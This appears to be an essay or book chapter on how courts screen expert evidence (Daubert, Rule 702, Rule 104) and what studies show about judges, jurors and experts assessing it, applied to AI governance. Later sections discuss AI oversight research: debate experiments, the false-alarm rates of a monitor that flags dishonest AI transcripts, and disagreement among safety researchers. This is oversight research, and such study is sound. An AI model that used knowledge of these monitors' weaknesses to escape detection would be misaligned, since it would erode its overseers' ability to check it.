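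The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye*. Rule 702 let experts testify to "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge" and did not mention general acceptance. Justice Harry Blackmun read "knowledge" to mean more than "subjective belief or unsupported speculation." The judge therefore has to assess whether the expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and whether it fits the dispute. Blackmun illustrated fit with the phases of the moon. An astronomer can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but knowing that the moon was full does not help it decide whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless there is good evidence that the two are linked.

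Blackmun suggested several things for judges to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- how often the technique gives wrong answers
- whether there are standards for carrying it out
- how widely scientists in the field accept it

None of these is decisive. Good new work may be unpublished, and Blackmun noted that publication does not always correlate with reliability. He also told judges to evaluate only the expert's principles and methods, not the conclusions.

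The Court used "reliable" to mean trustworthy, and it tied trustworthiness to scientific validity. Scientists use the word differently: they call an instrument reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five pounds too high is reliable in the scientist's sense, but it would fail the Court's test. An AI evaluation that produces the same score every time could also fail, if the score doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

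*Daubert* was supposed to be more permissive than *Frye*, since judges could now admit evidence based on a sound new method before its field had accepted it. But when the Supreme Court sent the case back, the appeals court applied the new test and, in 1995, excluded the families' evidence again.

### Gaps in reasoning and experts who aren't scientists

The next case concerned Robert Joiner, an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, who often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers. Some of the fluid contained PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Joiner, who had smoked for about eight years, developed lung cancer, and his experts concluded that the PCBs had promoted it. The trial judge excluded their testimony. An appeals court reversed her decision, reasoning that it should review the exclusion of expert testimony especially strictly.

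In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court told appeals courts to overturn a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude expert testimony only for "abuse of discretion." Two judges can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same evidence and both be upheld. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that the Court had not held that admitting the testimony of Joiner's experts would have been wrong.

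The Court also found that the trial judge had good grounds for her ruling. The animal studies involved infant mice that had received massive injections of concentrated PCBs and developed a different kind of cancer from Joiner's. In two of the four studies of people, the researchers had declined to link PCBs to lung cancer. The third didn't mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also swallowed toxic rice oil. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. That made *Daubert*'s line between methods and conclusions hard to maintain, and the Court admitted that the two "are not entirely distinct."

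Stevens objected that the experts had weighed all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, while the trial judge had rejected them one at a time. His objection has merit, because several weak studies with similar findings can support a conclusion that none of them supports alone. The majority thought the judge could find the studies insufficient even when taken together, but it also discussed them one at a time.

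*Joiner* and *Daubert* concerned scientists, but in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) the U.S. Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to every kind of expert. A tire on the Carmichael family's minivan had blown out, killing one passenger and injuring others. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, had worked at Michelin for ten years. He looked for four signs that a driver had underinflated or overloaded a tire, and if he found fewer than two, he concluded that a defect had caused the failure. On this tire he saw traces of all four but judged them insignificant. He also could not say whether the tire had traveled 10,000 miles or 50,000.

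The appeals court thought *Daubert* did not apply to Carlson because he relied on experience rather than science. The Supreme Court replied that no clear line separates the two and that jurors need protection from unreliable expertise of either kind. Judges may use whichever of the *Daubert* factors make sense. For a perfume tester who can tell 140 odors apart at a sniff, for example, a judge might ask whether others in the trade would accept the way she prepares. The general aim is for experts to use "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in their ordinary work. The Court also made the question narrow. The judge had to decide whether Carlson could reliably tell what had happened to this particular tire, not whether engineers can learn a lot by looking at tires, which nobody doubted.

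### Rule 702 and the habit it was meant to end

In 2000, the rule-makers wrote these decisions into Rule 702, which now has four requirements. The toxicologist in the solvent case could fail any of them.

| Requirement | How the toxicologist could fail it |
|---|---|
| (a) Her knowledge will help the fact-finder | She explains only that solvents can be dangerous, which jurors already know |
| (b) She has enough facts or data | She never found out how much solvent the worker breathed in |
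| (c) Her principles and methods are reliable | She uses a blood test that nobody has validated |
| (d) Her opinion reflects a reliable application of them | She draws a confident conclusion about light exposure from good studies of heavy exposure |

Many judges did not enforce Rule 702(b) and (d). If an expert had too little data or had misapplied a good method, they let her testify and left the opponent to expose the problem in cross-examination. They treated admissibility, which the judge decides, as a question of weight, which the jury decides. The official note to the 2023 amendment called such rulings "an incorrect application" of the rules, according to *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023* (HCBA Lawyer, 2023).

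*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) explains how the habit survived. Daniel Capra, a law professor who has worked for the federal committee on evidence rules since 1996, writes that there is "language in *Daubert* for everyone." Judges who wanted to admit evidence could quote the passage about "shaky but admissible" testimony. The stricter standard was in a footnote that cited an earlier case about a rule that did not state the standard.

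The 2023 amendment wrote the standard into Rule 702. The side offering the expert must now show "to the court" that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets the requirements. The committee first proposed "preponderance of the evidence," which means the same thing, and received more than 500 comments, many of them hostile. Some critics feared that the phrase would limit judges to considering admissible evidence, and others that it would move fact-finding from the jury to the judge. The committee rejected both readings in its report, which is reproduced in Open Casebook's *New Amendment to Fed. R. of Evidence 702 and Committee Note*. It answered the concern about fact-finding by saying that judges have always found the facts that determine admissibility. It still changed the phrase to avoid the argument, and added "to the court" to make clear that the judge decides whether the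 requirements are met.

The amendment also changed requirement (d), which had required that the expert "has reliably applied" the method and now requires that her opinion "reflects a reliable application" of it. This makes it easier for a judge to exclude a conclusion that goes further than the method allows. Capra had wanted to ban overstatement outright. He surveyed reported federal criminal cases and found that forensic experts, such as those who compare fingerprints or bullets, had overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of them. The Justice Department opposed a ban, and other committee members worried that lawyers would argue over small points of wording. The compromise was the small change to (d), with a note advising forensic experts not to claim complete certainty when their methods are subjective.

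### Two ways for a judge to find a fact

Before ruling on admissibility, a judge often has to settle a factual question, such as whether a method works. Rule 104 governs how she does this and contains two standards that are easy to confuse.

Rule 104(a) covers most questions of admissibility. The Supreme Court interpreted it in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), a drug case in which prosecutors offered recorded statements by the defendant's alleged accomplice. The statements were admissible only if the two men had been conspiring, and the Court held that the judge must find this more likely than not before admitting them.

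Rule 104(b) covers evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), prosecutors accused a man of selling videotapes he knew were stolen, and they offered evidence that he had also sold suspiciously cheap televisions. That evidence was relevant only if the televisions were stolen too. The Court held that the judge could admit it if a jury could reasonably find it more likely than not that they were stolen, even if the judge was not convinced.

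Suppose a judge hears both sides and decides there is a 40% chance that the toxicologist's method is reliable. Under Rule 104(a), she must exclude the testimony because her own estimate is below 50%. Under Rule 104(b), she would instead ask whether a reasonable juror could put the chance above 50%, even though she doesn't. If good scientists disagree about the method, the answer may be yes, and she could admit the testimony. If she thought no reasonable juror could go above 50%, she would have to exclude it under either rule.

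Rule 104(a) governs whether expert testimony is reliable enough to admit. According to Capra, judges were in effect applying Rule 104(b) when they let the jury decide whether an expert had sufficient data and had applied her method reliably. Under Rule 104(b), a judge could admit testimony even if the judge thought it probably failed those requirements.

There are two standards because jurors are better at answering some questions than others. If they decide that the televisions weren't stolen, they can easily ignore the evidence about them. But if a toxicologist's testimony is unreliable, they may never realize that they should ignore it.

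Even with a clear 50% line, the outcome can depend on whether the judge considers the requirements separately or together. If the toxicologist has a 70% chance of meeting each of requirements (b), (c) and (d), a judge who takes them one at a time will admit her testimony. But if these chances are independent, the chance that she meets all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so a judge who considers them together will exclude it. It isn't clear from the wording of Rule 702 which approach is correct. In practice the chances are rarely independent, because careful experts tend to be careful about everything, and this makes the difference smaller.

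### The amendments proposed in August 2026

Rule 104(a) still doesn't state its standard of proof. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published on August 14, would add the standard and make a larger change to Rule 104(b). The public can comment until February 15, 2027, and the committee may then revise or withdraw the amendments. If the Supreme Court adopts them and Congress doesn't intervene, they will take effect on December 1, 2028.

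The one-sentence change to Rule 104(a) requires whoever offers the evidence to prove preliminary facts by a preponderance unless another rule provides otherwise. This is already the law under *Bourjaily*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which voted unanimously for both changes, explained that leaving the standard out of the rule had caused the trouble with Rule 702. After 2023, some people had also begun to argue that every new evidence rule would have to repeat the standard to avoid doubt.

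The change to Rule 104(b) would abolish "conditional relevance," the idea that some evidence is relevant only if another fact is true. Berman's *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead* quotes the original 1972 explanation. In that explanation, the relevance of a spoken warning is conditional because the warning can't show that someone had notice of a danger unless he heard it. Evidence that an accused murderer bought a weapon the day before the killing, by contrast, is relevant without any such condition.

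The committee now thinks this contrast was a mistake, based on the legal scholar Ronald Allen's argument that evidence always needs a further premise to connect it to the case. For example, buying a weapon is relevant only if people who buy weapons are more likely to use them. If all relevance is conditional, a special rule for conditional relevance makes no sense.

Because the special rule in Rule 104(b) covered only conditional relevance, ordinary relevance technically fell under the stricter Rule 104(a), an oddity most judges ignored. Some judges made the more serious mistake of treating admissibility requirements as mere "conditions" and applying the lower standard to them. The committee found that even judges who applied the law correctly spent time on hearings about conditions that hardly mattered.

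Under the proposal, evidence would be relevant if a jury could reasonably find that it makes an important fact more or less likely. The judge could draw on common knowledge, including what local people know. In the committee's example, a company is accused of causing an explosion by mishandling ammonium nitrate fertilizer. A judge in farming country could assume that jurors know the fertilizer is dangerous, but in a city, someone would probably have to tell them.

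The proposal would have little direct effect on expert witnesses, since Rule 702 already contains the stricter standard. It is useful because it states the principle behind the two standards. According to the draft note, the lower standard is for questions that jurors are as well placed as the judge to answer and on which they are unlikely to be misled. AI governance could use the same principle to decide which evidence needs an expert gatekeeper and which can go straight to a legislature or a citizens' assembly.

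### What a threshold trades off

Any threshold will let in some unreliable evidence and keep out some that is sound. The Supreme Court accepted in *Daubert* that screening would sometimes keep "authentic insights and innovations" from the jury. Justice Blackmun reasoned that scientists can keep revising their conclusions, but that a court has to settle a dispute quickly and for good.

The best threshold depends on which mistake is worse, as it did for the engineer deciding whether a repair was secure. Let *p* be the probability that a method is reliable, *A* the cost of wrongly admitting it, and *E* the cost of wrongly excluding it. By the same calculation, the gatekeeper should admit it when

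*p* > *A* / (*A* + *E*).

The 50% standard in Rule 702 is right if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Suppose a plaintiff has only one expert, so excluding her would end the case, and her method has weaknesses that a competent lawyer could easily explain to a jury. As invented values, let *A* be 2 and *E* be 8, which makes the threshold 2/10, or 20%. A method with a 40% chance of being reliable should go to the jury, because the expected loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from admitting it and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 from excluding it.

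The second example, also invented, is about AI oversight. A company offers a regulator a new test that appears to show that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. The officials who will decide on the release can't check the test themselves, and an established test would take only two more weeks. Let *A* be 9 and *E* be 1, which makes the threshold 90%. If the technical staff think there is an 80% chance that the new test is reliable, they should exclude it, even though 80% is well above the threshold a court would apply. Admitting the test has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and excluding it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

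*A* depends heavily on who hears the evidence. If jurors can spot a bad method once a lawyer points out its flaws, admitting it does little harm and the threshold should be low. If an expert's title impresses them whatever the lawyer does, the threshold should be higher. Disputes about how strict judges should be are therefore partly about how good juries are. In *Daubert*, the manufacturer warned that without *Frye*, juries would fall for absurd pseudoscience. Blackmun thought the manufacturer was "overly pessimistic" about juries.

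Courts rightly don't let judges set a new threshold for each case, because a judge who did so would be taking a side before the evidence began. Suppose the new test in the second illustration had found that the model was dangerous. Wrongly admitting that result might cause only a short delay, while wrongly excluding it could be disastrous. A gatekeeper who followed the formula would then apply a much lower threshold to the same test because she preferred one kind of error to the other. This may be sensible for a safety regulator whose priorities a legislature has set in public, but not for a judge in a trial.

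### Who is competent to judge a method

The main criticism of *Frye* is that it lets the people whose work is in question decide. The Supreme Court observed in *Kumho Tire* that general acceptance doesn't show that a method is reliable if the whole discipline is unreliable, as with astrology. The result can also depend heavily on how a judge defines the field. Physiologists in 1923 hadn't accepted the lie detector, but lie-detector examiners presumably would have.

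This is a practical problem in forensic science. A 2017 symposium and a report by the president's science advisers convinced Capra that nearly all forensic disciplines are subjective, with untested premises and no known error rate. Their examiners accept them anyway. A defender of *Frye* can reply that the judge should have asked statisticians too, and that a judge who counts specialists' opinions at least isn't relying on her own grasp of the science. The record since 1993 gives this reply some support. Federal judges have been free to reject doubtful forensic methods under *Daubert*, but Capra reports that most courts have followed their precedents despite critical scientific reports.

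The same criticism applies to AI evaluation. Evaluators come from a small professional community, so general acceptance among them would show only that the community trusts its own methods.

*Daubert* avoids this problem by giving the decision to a judge, who usually isn't a scientist. Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that *Frye* was no longer the law but objected that judges had neither the duty nor the authority to become "amateur scientists." He said he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability." He suspected that some other federal judges wouldn't know either, and surveys of judges suggest he was right.

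Justice Stephen Breyer tried to answer him in *Joiner*. Breyer admitted that judges lack scientific training but listed ways they can get help. They can narrow the disputed issues before trial, question the experts at a hearing, hire law clerks with scientific training, or appoint an expert of their own. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had suggested in a brief that scientific organizations could recommend these experts. A judge who does these things is better placed to assess the evidence than a jury that hears it once, in whatever order the lawyers choose. But a judge who gets help may still not understand the science. Capra, who had 40 years' experience with evidence law, recalls hearing the difference between a "match" and a "source identification" explained at four meetings without ever understanding it.

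A newer criticism is that judges face a hard choice even when they understand the science. Peruzzi and Cevolani (2024), in *The gatekeeper's dilemma*, distinguish whether a method is reliable in general from whether the expert applied it correctly in this case. If the judge asks only about the method, she will admit experts who have misused good methods. If she also asks about its application, she will often have no way to answer because the field has no agreed rules for applying it.

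Their examples are two antitrust cases. In *Concord Boat v. Brunswick* (2000), boat builders accused an engine maker of using discounts to shut out its rivals. Their expert, the Stanford economist Robert Hall, used a standard textbook model of two competing firms. He concluded that with fair competition, Brunswick and its rival would each have had half the market. But Brunswick had held about 75% before the discounts began, so Hall was attributing to the discounts sales that Brunswick had been making without them. The appeals court ruled the testimony inadmissible.

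In the government's case against American Express, the economist Janusz Ordover used instrumental variables, a statistical technique that estimates cause and effect with the help of an extra variable, the instrument. The estimates are misleading if the instrument is only weakly related to the supposed cause, and the government argued that Ordover's instruments were too weak. But the government's own expert admitted that economists have no clear line between weak and strong instruments. In 2014 Judge Nicholas Garaufis allowed the testimony, noting that regression analysis is a well-established method.

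Peruzzi and Cevolani consider three solutions. The first is for experts to follow their field's rules, which works for DNA tests because laboratories have detailed procedures for them. Economics, psychology and medicine mostly lack such rules, and opponents challenge experts from these fields especially often. The second is for the judge to appoint a neutral expert, but if economists have no agreed line, a neutral economist doesn't have one either. The third is the 2023 amendment, which requires judges to check how experts applied their methods. Peruzzi and Cevolani support the amendment but think it leaves judges with questions they can't answer.

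Calling such questions "basically impossible" to answer overstates a real dilemma. The judge only has to decide what is more likely than not, and she can often do this without a rule. The court in *Concord Boat* had no rule for how realistic an economic model must be, yet the judges could see that this one did not account for Brunswick's 75% share. Carlson's trouble estimating the tire's mileage was just as plain. Economists also have a well-known rule of thumb for weak instruments, though they dispute it. Judges can catch serious misapplications this way and leave close calls to cross-examination. They will get some close calls wrong, as any gatekeeper would.

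The American Express ruling also looks better because the case had no jury. Judge Garaufis would decide the facts himself, so he risked little by admitting a doubtful analysis that he could later discount. If a judge tries California's suit against OpenAI without a jury, she will likewise have less need to screen the experts in advance, but she will have to read any evidence she excludes and then try to disregard it.

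## How well judges, jurors and experts assess technical evidence

Screening expert evidence protects a jury only if the gatekeeper judges that evidence better than the jurors would. Chief Justice Rehnquist doubted in *Daubert* that judges could do this, and psychologists have since tested how well judges, lawyers and jurors assess expert evidence. In most of these experiments, researchers write a sound version and several flawed versions of an expert's testimony, show each participant one of them, and check whether participants judge the flawed versions less favorably.

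### How judges handle flawed studies

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the *Daubert* factors. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific theory must be open to being proved wrong by evidence, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. About nine in ten approved of their role as gatekeepers, but only about half thought their education had prepared them for it. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, the old *Frye* test. The survey tested whether judges could explain these ideas, which is different from spotting a bad study. A judge who can't define falsifiability may still notice that an expert ignored an obvious rival explanation.

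*The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations of psychological science* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested more directly whether judges can recognize flawed research. State judges in Florida read about a sexual harassment suit in which a psychologist wanted to describe her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behavior toward women at work. Some judges read about a sound version of the study. The others read about a version with one of three flaws: it had no control group, it had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or the researcher's expectations could have influenced the participants.

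Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the testimony, and neither the study's flaws nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal affected their decisions. Most would therefore have kept even the sound study from the jury. They tended to exclude testimony they considered invalid, as *Daubert* requires, but they were poor at identifying it. Judges with scientific training were more critical of the confounded study than other judges, but no better at noticing the missing control group or the risk of bias.

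Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarizes a similar experiment that Jacqueline Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera ran in 2019. They asked 111 judges and 95 lawyers to read about a psychologist who had measured a litigant's intelligence. In the best version, she used a highly consistent test and didn't know what result to expect. In another, she knew what to expect, which could have biased her, and in the third, she used a less consistent test. The judges were about equally willing to admit all three. They were much more lenient than the Florida judges had been, but the rulings didn't follow the quality of the evidence in either experiment.

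The lawyers noticed the less consistent test but not the risk of bias, and neither flaw affected whether they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony. This matters because judges usually screen evidence only when a lawyer objects. Kovera and two colleagues had earlier shown lawyers the materials from the harassment case. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera recalls that 95% of those lawyers would have tried to exclude the testimony whether or not the study was sound, so their objections would have given a judge little information about its quality.

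Judges in these experiments ruled on short written summaries. A real judge reads arguments from both sides and can question the experts at a hearing, so may do better. The history of forensic science suggests that these safeguards often aren't enough. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, describe the case of Cameron Todd Willingham, whom Texas executed in 2004 for killing his children in a house fire. Experts had testified that certain signs proved arson, although nobody had tested whether those signs could distinguish arson from an accident. A month after the conviction, the leading organization of fire investigators published tests showing that the signs could not. During 12 years of appeals, nobody asked a court to reconsider the testimony.

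The trial took place before *Daubert*, and one case can't show how often judges make such mistakes. But Hans and Saks also report that, as of 2018, no court had ruled bite-mark identification inadmissible. Voiceprint identification and the chemical matching of bullet lead had disappeared after scientific bodies, rather than judges, found they lacked a sound basis.

Actual rulings also vary with the litigant and the judge. Sociologists analyzed 811 rulings on expert evidence by federal trial judges from 2015 to 2018, and ranked the litigants by their capacity to fight lawsuits, from individuals up to the federal government. After adjusting for the type of case and other factors, they estimated that the most disadvantaged litigants had a 13% chance of getting an opponent's evidence fully excluded, compared with 35% for the most advantaged. Higher-status litigants did better before the most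 conservative judges and worse before the most liberal ones.

These figures don't show which rulings were right. Rich litigants can hire better experts, and they may settle cases when they dislike the judge. The researchers inferred each judge's ideology from the politicians involved in the appointment, which is a rough measure. Still, better experts alone would not explain why the advantage reverses with the judge's politics.

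### How jurors handle flawed studies and statistics

Jurors miss many of the same flaws. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave 223 people eligible for jury service a simulated child abuse case in which the defense expert described his own study of witnesses' memory. Participants rated the study lower when it lacked a control group, but not when it had a confound or experimenter bias. The control group result conflicts with Kovera's overview, which lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors overlook. The Florida judges overlooked a missing control group in a different study, so jurors may be at least as good at noticing this flaw.

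Statistical evidence is harder to assess. Suppose a defendant's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, and one person in a million has the same profile. In a country of 330 million people, about 330 have that profile, so the match alone doesn't identify the defendant. But people can mistakenly conclude that there is only one chance in a million that someone else left the sample. According to Hans and Saks, presenting the figure as a frequency ("one out of every million people") instead of a probability can cause the opposite mistake, leading jurors to give the match too little weight.

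Evidence about AI can mislead people in the same way. A monitoring system that wrongly flags one honest transcript in 1,000 will raise about 100 false alarms if it checks 100,000 honest transcripts. If it also checks 10 dishonest transcripts and catches all of them, a flagged transcript has only about a 9% chance of being dishonest. Credentials don't reliably prevent people from misreading such results. Doctors who regularly advise patients about mammograms sometimes misinterpret a positive result, even when they have all the information they need.

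Jurors also respond to the expert's experience and certainty. In *Communicating Forensic Science*, Schweitzer (2016) filmed realistic mock trials about a bite mark in a rape case and a fingerprint in an attempted murder, and showed them to 876 people, who deliberated in groups of six to eight. Another 904 people read short versions online. The expert's experience increased the credibility of the evidence the most, while whether anyone had scientifically tested the method made no difference overall. In a second experiment, an expert who was certain that the evidence came from the defendant was more than three times as likely to get a guilty vote as one who called it merely "consistent" with him.

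Schweitzer found these results troubling because there is no evidence that more experienced forensic examiners are more accurate. The expert's experience affected how credible the evidence seemed but did not directly change verdicts. Jurors also had their own views about the methods. When the expert conceded that errors were possible, jurors trusted the bite mark less but the fingerprint slightly more. In *Study of Juror Judgments*, Martin and Moore (2018) caution that other forensic methods might produce different results. Jurors don't always ignore the quality of expert evidence. In a separate simulated murder case, people found lower-quality evidence less persuasive.

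### What cross-examination, opposing experts and deliberation change

The Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing witnesses to expose weak testimony. Cross-examination seems to work for simple flaws. According to Kovera's overview, a well-informed cross-examination helped jurors recognize a missing control group but did not help them see that a study had measured the wrong thing. Chorn and Kovera's second experiment had a cross-examiner question the psychologist about her intelligence test in front of 192 mock jurors. In some versions, she admitted that her expectations could have made the test invalid. The questioning still did not help jurors tell good testing from bad.

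Opposing experts can make jurors' assessments worse. In two of the studies Kovera describes, hearing a second expert led jurors to doubt both, which is unfair to whichever one is right. In a third, the opposing expert did help, by using a visual demonstration to go through the flaws in the first expert's evidence and explain why they undermined the conclusion. The same approach may help evaluators who testify about AI, since they will often need to explain an unfamiliar kind of test.

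Deliberation helps jurors assess some aspects of technical evidence. Jurors in Schweitzer's study at first gave little weight to forensic evidence that favored the defendant, but after deliberating they gave it almost as much weight as the expert's certainty. They remained indifferent to whether anyone had tested the method. Perhaps deliberation helps only when at least one juror remembers a fact or notices a flaw and can tell the others.

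Juries look better when researchers study whole verdicts. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided. The judge agreed with the jury in 78% of cases, and in most of the others the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. Judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would have agreed about 61% of the time even if their decisions had been unrelated. In a 2005 study of more than 300 trials, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found a similar rate of agreement and little sign that complex evidence led to disagreement.

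Judges overlook many of the same flaws as jurors, so their agreement with juries is weak evidence that juries are accurate. Doctors provide a better comparison in medical malpractice cases. Hans and Saks report that neutral doctors who confidentially assessed the same cases generally agreed with the juries. One reason may be that many technical cases depend partly on things jurors can judge, such as whether an expert contradicts himself or what happened in a disputed event that both experts consider decisive.

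Verdicts may also look better because mock trials leave out much of what happens in a real one. Schweitzer's videos lasted 35 to 40 minutes, and nobody's freedom depended on the outcome. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* reports an online experiment in which the quality of the research had no effect on judgments of guilt, but it warns against concluding that quality doesn't matter in court. The participants did not deliberate or hear opposing arguments, and they had no other evidence to compare with the research. Experiments like these are more useful for finding out which flaws people overlook than for estimating how often real juries get cases wrong.

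### Non-experts judging between AI debaters

None of these experiments used evidence about AI. The nearest substitute is research on "debate," in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. This resembles a trial with two opposing experts and a juror. AI safety researchers hope people could use debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do.

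Akbir Khan and colleagues reported an early success for debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. When weaker AI models acted as judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%.

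Khan and colleagues also tested a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer, right or wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment with human advisers, judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A regulator who hears only the developer's case for releasing a model is in much the same position as these judges.

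The 2024 debaters had an easily defined advantage because they had read the story. Later experiments used harder questions and found smaller benefits. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues tested debates about COVID-19 claims and found that debate helped people who already held mainstream beliefs more than it helped skeptics.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life," hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They arranged the groups so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then made three short arguments each. The table shows how often the human judges chose the correct one of two statements.

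| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser argues for one answer | 51% | 49% |
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, then discussion among the judges | 52% | 62% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43% | 63% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

Debate helped, but a single adviser did not. However, only about 90 people judged the plain debates, too few to show clearly that their 58% accuracy was better than guessing. Voting gave the best results, although Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from existing answers rather than running separate groups. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% after the debate and 62% after the groups talked it over. Those discussions involved two to four judges and lasted no more than ten minutes, so they are weak evidence about a citizens' assembly that meets for several days.

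Weaker AI models cannot yet dependably replace lay judges. In the same experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. When panels of identical models deliberated, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that alone had the wrong one. In more varied panels, the lone wrong judge gave up its answer more often. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which weaker AI systems tried to oversee stronger ones in four different games. Debate worked best, but every method failed more often as the stronger system improved.

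### How often AI safety researchers agree

AI specialists, the natural alternative if lay people have trouble with technical evidence, may also disagree with each other. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much they disagree in *TASTE*, while building a benchmark to test whether AI models can judge safety research. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

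On their initial scores, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was higher on 92 pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the answer seemed clear. For each of these pairs, one researcher had reported strong confidence after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Scores from other researchers favored the same proposal 77% of the time, which is the benchmark's better-known figure, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. The best AI model tested, Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time.

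Discussion did not raise the researchers' overall agreement, which was 53% beforehand and 49% afterward, but among judgments made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. The lay judges in the debate experiments also had some sense of when they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all lay judges. In both groups, however, most people were not that confident.

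The researchers disagreed for several reasons, according to transcripts of their discussions. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on future models. In 21%, they differed over how much a proposal's importance, novelty or feasibility should count, which is partly a value judgment. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. They had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and the number of misreadings gives that objection some support.

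Another experiment found little agreement. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience judged each of 60 pairs of AI research proposals, one from an AI model and the other from a published paper. They were unanimous only 5% to 12% of the time. If each had chosen at random between the first proposal, the second and a tie, they would have been unanimous about 11% of the time.

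Neither experiment measured accuracy, because nobody knew which proposals would have led to better research. Choosing a promising project also depends more on taste than checking whether a safety test measures what it should does, so experts may agree more often about evidence than about proposals. Until someone tests this, a regulator should be wary of relying on one specialist to screen evidence about AI, because another might have decided differently. Asking several specialists to score the evidence separately and state their confidence would at least reveal any disagreement.

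## When passing a screen is taken as proof

People who receive screened evidence can misread what the screening means, however carefully specialists or judges did it. A gatekeeper decides only whether something is good enough to consider. A juror or regulator may treat that approval as a finding that a claim is true or a product is safe, when nobody has made that finding.

*Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes trials in which scientists on opposite sides testified about whether the weed killer Roundup caused a plaintiff's non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The scientists contradicted each other, so some of the testimony that reached the jury must have been wrong. Some juries found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer, Monsanto. After one jury found that Roundup had probably caused a man's cancer, the judge wrote that "the metaphorical jury is still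 out" on whether its active ingredient causes the disease at all.

### The gatekeeper effect

N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks tested for this misreading in *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2009), which reports two mock-trial experiments with undergraduates. The students read a trial summary that included an expert's scientific evidence. Schweitzer and Saks varied the evidence's quality, the expert's credibility and what the students learned about the judge's ruling. They also had students evaluate the same evidence outside a courtroom setting.

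Students who read the evidence as part of a trial were less critical of it and more persuaded by it. Schweitzer and Saks called this the gatekeeper effect, in which people give evidence extra credence because they assume a gatekeeper has checked it. Telling students that the judge had evaluated the evidence made no further difference, and the researchers concluded that the students had already assumed the judge had done so.

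That reading is plausible, but a trial differs from other settings in more than the judge's screening. Witnesses swear an oath, and the other side can question them. Students might have trusted the evidence for those reasons, in which case telling them about the judge would also have changed nothing. A blog post about the study, *Can 'gatekeeper effect' bolster weak opinions?* (2009), gives the original explanation some support, reporting that students' trust in the evidence depended heavily on whether they thought a judge had found it acceptable.

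The post also points out that jurors may give an expert credit for passing a screening she never went through, since some states don't follow *Daubert* and even federal judges may not screen an expert if nobody objects.

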